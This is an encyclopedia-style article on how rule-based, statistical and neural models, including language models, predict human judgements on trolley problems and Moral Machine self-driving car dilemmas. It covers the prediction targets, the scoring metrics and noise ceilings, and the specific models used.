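# Machine prediction of human moral judgements about isolated dilemmas

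## What is predicted and how success is measured

Machine prediction of moral judgement uses written rules, statistical models or neural networks to try to forecast what people will say about a described moral case. Most of the cases are isolated dilemmas, which are short stories with a fixed set of options that people judge without further information and without consequences. The best-known ones belong to the trolley problem, a family of cases that grew out of a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. The death in the switch case is a side effect of saving the five, whereas in the footbridge case the large person's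 body stops the trolley, and pushing them takes physical force.

People answer the two cases differently. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put them to 70,000 website visitors in ten languages, asking "What should the man in blue do?", where the man in blue is the bystander. Averaged over the countries, 81% chose to divert the trolley in the switch case and 51% chose to push in the footbridge case. In a third case, the loop, the side track bends back towards the five, so the trolley would still reach them if the one person's body did not stop it. Here 72% chose to divert the trolley. The three cases ranked in the same order in every country.

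The machine receives the vignette, the written or pictured description that respondents also saw, and predicts what people will say. It does not have to settle what the man in blue should do.

### Majority, distribution, individual

A predictor can target the majority verdict (the answer that more than half of the respondents gave), the response distribution (the share of respondents who gave each answer), or one person's answer.

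The majority verdict is a fair summary of the switch case, but in the footbridge case it hides a nearly even split, since "push" wins at 51% and would lose at 49%. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier evaluations of language models for scoring them against majority opinion and so overlooking how well they could reproduce a range of views. Among the 135 everyday dilemmas in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), some came close to consensus and others to an even split. Where the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority was usually more certain. Near an even split, either side could be more certain, so a 55/45 result doesn't necessarily mean that everyone is unsure.

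Predicting one person's judgements requires some information about that person, usually their answers to other cases. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) used judgements from ten thousand visitors to the Moral Machine, a website on which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The paper fitted its model to each visitor's first eight judgements and tested it on the remaining five.

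The value of any prediction target depends on whom researchers ask and how they ask. Awad and colleagues also collected their trolley answers from volunteers on the Moral Machine site, and they estimate that about a third of these volunteers were young, college-educated men. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, 18% of the students who read the footbridge case in their native language chose to push, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. A predictor that had learned the 51% figure perfectly would overestimate the native-language result by 33 points.

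### The wording of the question

Datasets also differ in the type of response they collect. Respondents may judge whether an act is permissible, rate how wrong it is on a scale, or choose one of the options, either for a character in the story or for themselves.

In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) had 240 students answer yes or no to both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" after each dilemma. On average, 43% of answers to the first question and 51% of answers to the second favoured the greater number, so some students said they would do what they had just called unacceptable. The gap reversed when the potential victim was a close relative, so no fixed correction would convert answers to one question into answers to the other.

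Judgements of permissibility and wrongness can also differ. Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, in *Within your rights*, used everyday cases such as an airline passenger who declines to change seats so that newlyweds can sit together. In their first experiment, the 311 participants on average rated such conduct as morally bad but morally permissible. The stakes in trolley cases make that combination less likely, but wording still affects the answers. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, had 660 people judge sacrificial dilemmas under six wordings. Respondents judged the sacrifice more harshly when asked whether the agent should do it, or whether it was the best action, than when the question used "wrong", "blame", "impermissible" or "unacceptable". Adding that the act was illegal affected ratings of impermissibility almost twice as much as the other ratings,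 although this difference was no longer significant in an analysis by dilemma.

According to *Moral judgment reloaded*, O'Hara and colleagues (2010) found that people judged more severely when the question contained "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it contained "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The overall effect was small, about 2% of the variation in answers, and they concluded that wording does not undermine psychological research on moral judgement. That may be reasonable for someone testing a theory of how people think, but the eight-point difference that Tassy and colleagues found between two wordings would be a substantial error for someone forecasting the share of people who give each answer.

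Some response formats are ambiguous. Many studies have asked whether an act is "appropriate", but *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* complains that a "yes" may then mean that the act is permissible or that it is required. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* includes both on one scale, from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Ratings are also hard to convert into choices. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, acting received an average morality rating of 47.2 in the switch case and 35.6 in the footbridge case. The order agrees with that of Awad and colleagues, but working out from 35.6 how many people would push requires an assumption about how high a rating must be to count as approval.

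### Describing judgements and endorsing them

The targets so far are all descriptive, meaning that they concern what people actually judge. A normative target would be the right answer itself, which no survey supplies. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) make this distinction and classify their own work, a large collection of verdicts from an internet forum, as descriptive. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) use the Moral Machine answers as the "ground truth" for testing language models, which means only that the models' answers are compared with the human ones. They add that the human answers reflect culturally specific biases and do not prescribe how any system should act. A predictor could forecast the 81% for the switch case exactly even if diverting the trolley were wrong, and a correct moral theory might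 predict people's answers badly. Whether agreement is any evidence for a verdict is a separate dispute.

### Theories written by hand and models learned from answers

One kind of predictor applies a written moral theory. For example, a rule might forbid harming a person as a means to a good end but sometimes allow harm as a side effect of a good end. In the trolley cases, this rule gives "divert" for the switch and "do not push" for the footbridge, and no one has to collect answers first. The other kind is a model trained on answers that people have already given. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits those answers. Lourie and colleagues call systems "top-down" if their designers define ethical behaviour explicitly and "bottom-up" if they learn it from examples.

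Many predictors mix the two. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted a choice model to Moral Machine answers. A choice model is a formula that calculates a value for each option from its features (coded properties such as the number of people on each side) and converts the difference in value into the probability that people will choose each option. The researchers chose the features, including moral principles, and estimated the weight of each from the answers. Their fullest initial version had 22 adjustable numbers. They also trained a neural network with over three thousand adjustable numbers, which received the raw description of each dilemma and had no moral principles built in.

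A model with that much freedom can reproduce the answers it was trained on and still fail to predict new ones. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained every model on 80% of the answers and scored it on the other 20%, the held-out data.

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Researchers can describe a case to it and ask for a judgement in words. They can also fine-tune it first, which means training it further on examples of one task, as Lourie and colleagues did with their forum verdicts. Held-out data give weaker protection with language models, because the original training text may already contain both the case and what people said about it. To reduce this risk, Russo and colleagues, who took their dilemmas from one part of Reddit, a large internet forum, had a language model retell each post in neutral terms. They then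 kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from that part of Reddit.

### Accuracy, correlation and distance

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that match the human answer. That answer may be a majority verdict or one person's reply, so "accuracy" can refer to two quite different scores. Accuracy also overstates the skill of a predictor that always gives the most common answer. In a sample of Lourie and colleagues' forum data, 54.4% of individual judgements held the other party to be in the wrong, so a program that always answered "the other party" would be 54.4% accurate without reading the dilemmas. For this reason, they report F1, which is calculated for each possible answer as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of forecasts of that answer that were right) and recall (the share of instances of that answer that the predictor found). The "macro" version averages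 F1 equally over the answers, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Agrawal and colleagues add the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly drawn decision that went one way than to a randomly drawn decision that went the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Correlation measures whether forecasts rise and fall with the human values from case to case. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. A constant error doesn't affect it, so forecasts that are all 30 points too low can still correlate perfectly.

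Distance measures compare the model's share of each answer with the human share. Russo and colleagues ask a model about each dilemma as many times as there are human judgements on it, then take the absolute difference between the shares of model and human answers that call the act acceptable. With more than two possible answers, researchers can use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all the answers; with two answers, it gives the same number as Russo and colleagues' measure. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so large differences count for more. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Euclidean distance to compare 75 model configurations. Lourie and colleagues prefer cross-entropy, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to each answer,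 averages these logarithms over the answers people gave, and reverses the sign. Lower scores are better, and confident errors raise the score sharply.

All of these scores leave out people's reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared human and model rationales on 500 items and found that their moral grounds often differed even when the model's label matched the human majority.

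### A worked example

Suppose people judge three cases and split 90/10, 70/30 and 55/45, with the majority in favour of acting each time. The table compares three predictors. When predicting one person's answer, each predictor outputs the answer it estimates to be more common.

| Predicted share in favour of acting | Majority verdicts right | Individual answers right | Correlation with observed shares | Average distance |
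|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 (names the majority with certainty) | 100% | 71.7% | undefined | 28.3 points |
| 90, 70, 55 (states the observed shares) | 100% | 71.7% | 1 | 0 points |
| 60, 40, 25 (always 30 points too low) | 33.3% | 55% | 1 | 30 points |

The predictor in the top row gets every majority verdict right. It matches the individual judgements of 90%, 70% and 55% of people in the three cases, an average of about 71.7%. Its predicted shares are off by 10, 30 and 45 percentage points, so the error grows as people become more divided. The Euclidean distance between the predicted and actual shares is 55 points. Its correlation is undefined because its forecast never varies, and its cross-entropy is infinite because it assigns zero probability to answers that some people gave. The predictor in the bottom row correlates perfectly with the human shares but gets the majority wrong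 in two of the three cases.

Even with the exact shares, a predictor still scores 71.7% on individual answers, because whichever answer it gives in the 55/45 case, at least 45 people in a hundred gave the other one. This is the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given how much human answers vary. A score of 70% would be close to the maximum on these three cases but poor on cases where people split 95/5.

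The true shares are unknown in real data, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) estimates it for two-option choices, using groups of ten people who judged the same pairs of sentences. Predicting each person's choice from the majority vote of the other nine gives a lower bound on the ceiling, and including the person's own vote gives an upper bound. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) applies the same approach to correlations, using average rankings instead of votes. Lourie and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows how people answer each case on average but not how any particular person answered, and estimate its score from the counts of answers.

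Small panels make majority verdicts unreliable too. If a population splits 55/45, a random sample of nine people will have the wrong majority about 38% of the time. With a 90/10 split, this almost never happens. Half of the stories in the forum collection of Lourie and colleagues have eight judgements or fewer. On close cases with so few respondents, even a predictor that knew the population's true majority would sometimes be marked wrong because of sampling error.

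The 71.7% ceiling applies only to predictors that give the same forecast for everyone. A predictor that uses information about the respondent, such as earlier answers to similar cases, can score higher, but its accuracy is still limited by how often people change their own answers when asked again.

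## Rules written by hand for trolley cases

John Mikhail of Georgetown University proposed a set of written rules for the trolley cases in *Universal moral grammar* (2007) and developed them in later work. He borrows the idea of a grammar from linguistics. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people judge acts similarly, using rules they may be unable to state. He takes the rules from law and treats ordinary people as "intuitive lawyers". He also argues that the underlying ability is innate, though he claims only modest support from the evidence, and forecasts of trolley answers don't depend on whether he is right about this.

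### From a story to a verdict

The trolley vignettes never mention battery, means or side effects, so Mikhail has to explain how people get from the story to these categories. His "conversion rules" first put the events in order of time, then work out which event causes which, and mark the effects as good or bad (a death is bad, preventing one is good). They then separate the agent's goal from the means to it and from its side effects. Finally, they pick out anything with a legal name, such as battery, which is touching or striking someone without consent. Mikhail draws the result as a tree. The trunk runs from the agent's movement through the means to the goal, and the side effects branch off it.

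Stories often leave out the agent's intention, even though it can change how people judge the act. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), someone's raised hand hits a person who has suddenly got up from her chair. Observers may blame the hitter more for trying to hit her than for raising a hand to answer a question. When an act has both good and bad effects and the story gives no other clue to the agent's intention, Mikhail's conversion rules treat the good effects as intended.

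Mikhail then applies a prohibition of intentional battery and killing, together with the principle of double effect, an old doctrine in moral philosophy. His 2011 version, quoted in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017), allows a normally prohibited act that has both good and bad effects if the agent directly intends only the good effects and not the prohibited act itself, the good effects outweigh the bad, and no morally better alternative exists.

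In the switch case, the trolley strikes the one person without his consent, which is battery, and kills him, which is homicide. Neither event helps save the five, who would be just as safe if the side track were empty. Both are side effects, five lives outweigh one, and the bystander has no better option, so the rules permit diverting the trolley.

In the loop case, the collision is a means to the goal, so it moves to the trunk of the tree, and the rules forbid diverting the trolley. The rules also forbid pushing in the footbridge case, where the plan needs two unwanted contacts, the push and the collision.

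The rule against battery is important because the victim's death is not strictly a means in either case. The large person's body would stop the trolley even if he survived. A rule that forbade only intending someone's death might therefore permit the push.

### Working out what the agent intended

Mikhail's rules treat an effect as either intended or not. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, model intention as a matter of probability. They describe each case with an influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the resulting events and their value to the agent. Solving the diagram means finding the choice with the highest expected value.

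To find out what the agent intended, the researchers delete nodes from the diagram and solve it again. The agent intended the events in the smallest sets whose deletion changes the best choice. In the switch case, deleting the person on the side track changes nothing, because the agent would divert the trolley anyway. Deleting the five changes the choice, because the model attaches a small penalty to acting and the agent would no longer have a reason to act. The agent therefore intends to save the five, and the one death is a side effect. In the loop case, deleting the death changes nothing, but deleting the collision changes the choice, because the trolley would then run on to the five. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him, which is close to Mikhail's analysis.

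Intentions can also include later steps of a plan. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a track where throwing a switch steers the trolley away from one person and towards five, but a second switch can then send it down an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible by itself, but the model represents it as part of a plan to throw both switches and save everyone.

Observers don't know what the agent wants, so the model starts with assumptions about that too. It assigns a 10% chance that the agent wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, there is a separate 5% chance for each track that the agent wants the people on it dead. It also assigns a 55% chance that the agent follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case a brother counts as much as 30 strangers. The program draws many hypothetical agents from these assumptions, discards those who would not have thrown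 the switch, and counts how many of the rest had each intention. Someone who diverts a trolley from one stranger onto two strangers probably wanted to kill, but if the one person was the agent's brother, the agent may have wanted to save him.

The predicted share of people who call the act permissible is then

0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score,

where the intention score is 1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − p))), p is the probability that the agent intended harm, the lives score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3d)), and d is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. When the agent sacrifices one stranger for five, d is 4 and the lives score is about 0.77. If p is 0, the formula predicts that about 87% will approve. If p is 0.3, the prediction drops to about 55%.

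Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The respondents read eleven versions of the switch case in which Hank had thrown the switch, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. They said whether the act was permissible and whether Hank had acted in order to kill the people on the side track or to spare those on the main track. For the versions with the brother, the researchers also analysed what respondents thought Hank believed about valuing loved ones. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97 overall, and those of a version with fewer adjustable numbers correlated at 0.95.

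That is a close fit, and the model reproduces some subtle patterns, such as the falling approval for saving the brother as more strangers die. But the paper reports no test on held-out cases, and all eleven versions use the same track layout. For the loop case, the researchers checked only that the model correctly predicts less approval than in the switch case. The size of the fitted formula's error on the loop depends on what counts as intended harm. If the intended collision counts, p is close to 1 and the formula predicts about 16% approval. If only an intended death counts, it predicts about 87%, the same as for the switch. In the survey by Awad and colleagues, 72% chose to divert.

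### What the rules have to match

Awad and colleagues showed the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order and kept responses only from visitors who answered all three. Each of the 42 countries had at least 200 such visitors. The table compares the averages with the verdicts of Mikhail's rules and with whether each case involves physical contact, the feature emphasised in a rival theory.

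| Case | Chose to sacrifice the one | Mikhail's rules | Collision is a means | Agent touches the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | permitted | no | no |
| Loop | 72% | forbidden | yes | no |
| Footbridge | 51% | forbidden | yes | yes |

If "permitted" counts as a forecast that most people will act and "forbidden" as a forecast that most won't, Mikhail's rules are right only about the switch case. They are clearly wrong about the loop. They are narrowly wrong about the footbridge, where a shift of one or two points would reverse the majority, and where the question was what the man in blue should do, not what is permissible. The rules correctly rank the switch above the other two cases, but they give the loop and the footbridge the same verdict, even though 21 points separate them. The gap they do explain, between the switch and the loop, is only nine points.

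Earlier respondents' judgements of the footbridge case matched the rules better, and a fixed rule cannot adjust when judgements change. Feltz and May give acceptance rates of 85% for the switch and 12% for the footbridge as an example of the large differences that studies usually find. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to about 45–60% among people born after 1990, although the unusual make-up of their own sample may also have raised the figure.

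The cases ranked in the same order in every country, but people's willingness to sacrifice one person varied. Americans were among the most willing in the West, and people in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between the regions. The gap between switch and loop was fairly uniform across countries with large samples, but the gap between loop and footbridge varied considerably.

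Some of the variation is associated with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Among the countries with data on it, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. The association remained after Awad and colleagues controlled for individualism, religiosity and national income. They suggest that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. Correlations between countries can't establish that explanation, but a forecaster could still use them. Mikhail's rules don't take relational mobility into account.

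The uniform order fits the idea of a shared grammar better. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a separate study by Bago and colleagues found more support for sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case in all 45 countries it covered. Awad and colleagues think that such a pattern should be explained by basic cognitive processes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. The objection is fair, because different cultures could share a norm that produces the same order.

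### Means, contact and emotion

The footbridge differs from the switch in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference people respond to. A better test compares the loop with a variant called Man-in-Front, in which a heavy boulder behind the one person on the looping track would stop the trolley even if he weren't there. His death becomes a side effect, and nothing else of importance changes. In Mikhail's own data, 48% permitted the sacrifice in the loop and 62% in Man-in-Front. Hauser and colleagues found 56% and 72%. But Feltz and May also list two studies that found no difference. The figure was 89% for both cases in Zimmerman's study and 77% for both in May's.

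Feltz and May later combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. On average, people judged harm more severely when it was a means than when it was a side effect. The size of this difference depended mainly on whether the harm involved personal contact, such as pushing. So the distinction at the centre of Mikhail's theory does affect people's judgements, but it has little effect without personal contact.

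The psychologist Joshua Greene offers a rival explanation in which contact is central. His dual-process theory holds that moral judgements come from quick emotional responses and from slower, controlled reasoning. As *Moral dilemmas in females* summarises it, the idea of harming someone by direct contact sets off a strong emotional response, which people must overcome before they can approve of the push. Flipping the switch sets off little emotion, so reasoning about the number of lives prevails. Brain-imaging studies partly support this, since areas associated with emotion are more active when people consider "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge.

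The rule "allow the sacrifice unless it needs physical contact" predicts the switch and loop cases correctly and is wrong only on the footbridge, again by a very narrow margin. It also explains the larger gap in the table, between loop and footbridge, but not the smaller one between switch and loop. The two explanations can be combined. Feltz and May cite work by Greene and colleagues in which harm as a means and personal force affected judgements most strongly when both were present.

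The broader claim about emotion and reasoning is harder to support. If it is right, hurrying people or giving them a memory task should make them less willing to sacrifice one person for several. Such experiments have had inconsistent results, and when researchers pool them, the average shift is in the predicted direction but too small to distinguish from chance. There is some evidence that people switch between ways of judging for other reasons. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied less on a general rule and more on effortful reasoning as the stakes rose.

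In reply to theories based on emotion, Mikhail argues that a person must recognise that a case involves one human being deliberately harming another before it can upset them, and that this recognition already requires an analysis of acts, causes and intentions. This seems right about what a complete theory must include, but it doesn't show that double effect is the rule people apply after that analysis.

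### Encoding, and one verdict for many people

A researcher has to encode each case before any of these predictors can be applied, and the encoding can determine the prediction. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues drew hitting the man and killing him as separate nodes, although the vignette does not establish whether one node or two is correct. If they had drawn a single node for "hit and killed", the same deletion test would have classified his death in the loop case as intended.

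The range of cases is also narrow. *Moral judgment reloaded* used 46 dilemmas and found that judgements depend on personal force, whether the harm is intended, whether the victim would have died anyway, who benefits, and combinations of these factors. The 2015 formula has no term for whether the victim would have died anyway. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) now makes it easier to obtain more cases by generating them automatically.

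A rule also gives a single verdict on a case, while people's answers vary. Mikhail can explain this variation with a distinction from linguistics between competence, the rules a person knows, and performance, what the person does on a given occasion. People who know the same rules might answer differently because of inattention or a confusing story. They might also encode the case differently. Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to decide whether the death in the loop case is intended or merely foreseen. If everyone applied double effect, the 72% who diverted would be those who saw the collision as a side effect. Either explanation could be true, but a forecaster could not predict the 72% from either without a further theory of errors or of encoding. That theory would need its own numbers, which the forecaster would probably have to estimate from people's answers.

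*John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* raises a different objection, that Mikhail has not shown how the mental processes he describes produce an "ought". This is a problem for his account of the mind but matters less for prediction, where the output only has to match what people say.

### Letting a language model encode the case

Language models can now do part of the encoding. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model finds dilemmas in a text and translates the facts and the two competing duties into logical formulas. A program then checks the formulas for a conflict. Because the model is instructed to make the duties contradict each other where possible, a conflict in the output is weak evidence that readers would see one. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) instead groups scenarios by how people judged them. A language model then suggests what the scenarios in each group have in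 common, such as consent by the victim, and codes every scenario for these features.

*Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) compared this kind of encoding with human answers. Its main test used 148 short stories about breaking rules, not trolley cases. In some, a stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's house. The language model GPT-4 read each story and filled in the features, such as the size of the offer and the cost of repairing the damage, and a formula from moral psychology turned these into a predicted approval rate. Where no formula existed, the researchers fitted a regression, which estimates a weight for each feature from people's answers.

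This method matched the majority verdict in 84.1% of cases, about the same as GPT-4 without any formula, at 84.3%. But it was better at predicting the share of people who gave each verdict, with an average error of 11 percentage points, compared with 29 for GPT-4 alone. Much of this gain could come from fitting to people's answers rather than from moral theory, since the average error was 10 points when GPT-4 chose the features itself and a regression supplied the weights. With features coded by people, accuracy rose to 88.1% and the error fell to 8 points.

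Putting the structure of a moral theory in a language model's prompt is less dependable. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that prompts modelled on human reasoning bring models closer to human judgements. In the comparison by Kwon and colleagues, such a prompt raised the F1 score of the older InstructGPT from 53.9 to 64.5 but lowered GPT-4's from 83.2 to 67.0.

Kwon and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could be too accurate as an encoder. Its estimates of repair costs were close to the true costs, whereas people often overestimated them. In another set of stories, about fishing that could exhaust a lake's stock if enough people joined in, GPT-4, unlike people, calculated the consequences exactly as the researchers had. The formula's predictions were off by 13 points on average with GPT-4's figures, and by 6 points with people's own estimates.

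## Models fitted to the Moral Machine's road dilemmas

A program assembles each dilemma on the Moral Machine website from a list of coded features, so nobody has to encode the dilemmas. The site went online in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that visitors from 233 countries and territories had made there by December 2017.

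In each dilemma, a self-driving car has failed brakes, and the car will kill one group if it stays on course or another if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a man, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A visitor to the site answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

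The Moral Machine presents dilemmas in sessions of 13. One is entirely random, and the other twelve are split evenly among gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The program also randomly decides which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Because these features vary independently, researchers can separate their effects. But there are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor almost never sees the same one twice, and researchers can't use the data to measure how often people would change their answer to the same dilemma.

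### What visitors chose to spare

Awad and colleagues measure each preference as a difference between two probabilities. Visitors' probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than their probability of sparing elderly ones, averaged over the dilemmas' other features. For example, the difference would be 0.49 if they spared the young about 75% of the time and the elderly about 26%.

Visitors' three strongest preferences were for sparing the young over the old, humans over pets, and more characters over fewer. They also favoured people crossing legally and, less strongly, women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Among single characters, the probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing an adult man or woman.

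Awad and colleagues also looked at the 492,921 visitors who had answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics had a sizeable effect on any preference, and none reversed one. Men and women both tended to spare women, for instance, though women did so more. Visitors still disagreed with each other, but these six characteristics are of little use in predicting how.

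Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some countries France has influenced. The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women.

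Some of these differences correlate with features of the countries. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally, and visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Countries that were culturally more distant from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, also differed more from it in their moral preferences (a correlation of 0.49).

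The number of respondents per country in the cluster analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125, so a model fitted to all the decisions at once mainly reflects the countries with the most respondents.

The preferences also only describe what people favour, which may differ from what policy should require. In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed prohibiting any distinction between victims by personal features such as age. This conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest on the site. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the public, but they warn that those who refuse children special status will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when a self-driving car kills a child.

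### Utilities and penalties

Agrawal and colleagues fitted their models to the 15,226,477 decisions in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians. Their "utilitarian" choice model gives each type of character a utility and adds up the utilities on each side:

value of a side = Σ (utility of a character type × number of such characters on that side).

The probability of saving the left side is then

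e^(left value) / (e^(left value) + e^(right value)),

which depends only on the difference between the two values. Suppose the characters on the left have a total utility of 1.0 and those on the right 0.4. The difference is 0.6, and the model predicts that about 65% of people will save the left side. If saving that side requires the car to swerve, and swerving carries a penalty of 0.3, the difference shrinks to 0.3 and the prediction falls to 57%. Adding the same person to both sides changes neither figure.

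The model is utilitarian only in that it adds up values. Its utilities are the numbers that best fit the visitors' choices, so an executive can count for more than a homeless person, which few utilitarian philosophers would accept as a principle.

The "deontological" model ignores who the characters are. It penalises a side if the car must swerve to save it, and also if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally. The second penalty reflects the idea that people who break the law may give up some of their right to protection. The "hybrid" model adds these two penalties to the sum of utilities.

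The neural network received 42 numbers: 20 for the characters on the left, 20 for those on the right, one for the side the car was heading towards and one for the crossing signal. The hybrid model used the same information but assigned each type of character, such as a girl, the same utility on either side of the road. The network did not have this constraint and could combine the inputs in any way that improved its predictions.

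The held-out data consisted of whole dilemmas, with every answer to each. The table gives the models' scores on the full data, with accuracy measured on individual choices.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Hybrid after one round of improvement | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Hybrid after four rounds | 76.8% | 0.830 |
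| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Looking up the observed shares | 80.4% | 0.890 |

An earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), used 12,478,340 decisions to test even simpler models. A model that only counted lives, valuing every character equally, pets included, predicted 57.1% of decisions correctly. Giving humans one value and animals another raised this to 63.0%, and giving each type of character its own value raised it to 73.2%.

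Which model predicts best depends on how much data the models are fitted to. With a few thousand decisions, the size of a large laboratory experiment, the simpler choice models already predicted about as well as they ever would, while the network did badly. The network overtook them only at around 100,000 decisions.

The bottom row of the table estimates the noise ceiling by predicting the majority answer to each dilemma for everyone. This estimate, 80.4%, is too high because the majority answers come from the same responses used for scoring, and where only a few people judged a dilemma, the majority partly reflects chance. The true ceiling for a predictor that treats all respondents alike probably lies between the network's 76.8% and this estimate. The hybrid model, with 22 adjustable numbers, came within five percentage points of the estimate.

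The network also predicted the distribution of responses well on average. When Agrawal and colleagues plotted the observed shares against its predictions, the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001, close to the 1 and 0 that perfect forecasts would give. Its forecasts were therefore not systematically too confident or too cautious. Individual forecasts can still be far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the fitted line.

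### Finding the errors worth correcting

The network predicted slightly better than the hybrid model, so the hybrid model was missing something, but the network's thousands of weights don't show what. Researchers usually look for a pattern in the dilemmas where a simple model's predictions are furthest from the data. Agrawal and colleagues argue that with very large datasets it is better to look for one in the dilemmas where the simple model's predictions are furthest from the network's. They call this scientific regret minimization, because it concentrates on errors that a better model could have avoided.

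The argument is about noise. Let f be the true value for a dilemma, such as the share of all people who would save the left side. Let y be the value in the data, g the simple model's prediction and h the network's. If y is f plus random noise with variance σ², the average squared gap between the data and the simple model is

E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ².

Only the E(f − g)² part is the simple model's fault. The average squared gap between the network and the simple model is

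E(h − g)² = E(f − g)² + 2E[(f − g)(h − f)] + E(h − f)².

Here two terms that depend on the network's own error, h − f, replace the noise term. That error shrinks as the training data grow. Once the two terms together are smaller than σ², the network is a better standard for criticising the simple model than the data are. Nobody can check this condition directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that it held once the network outperformed the choice model.

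A model's largest errors may reflect noise in the data, since a few of a huge number of dilemmas will have extreme noise. The hybrid model's largest error concerned a car heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the four people, whereas the hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in those between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the humans, so changing the model to fit this outlier would have made it worse.

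They describe this result as noise, but it can't be ordinary sampling error. If the true share were about 17%, a sample of 649 people would almost never differ from it by more than five points, let alone 80. A recording fault or a burst of automated clicking seems more likely. In another dilemma, none of 1,124 respondents chose to kill the left side, although the network predicted 44.2%. The equations assume random noise of a constant size, which doesn't describe errors like these. Comparing the model with the network still helps, because one corrupted dilemma has little effect on a network trained on millions of other decisions.

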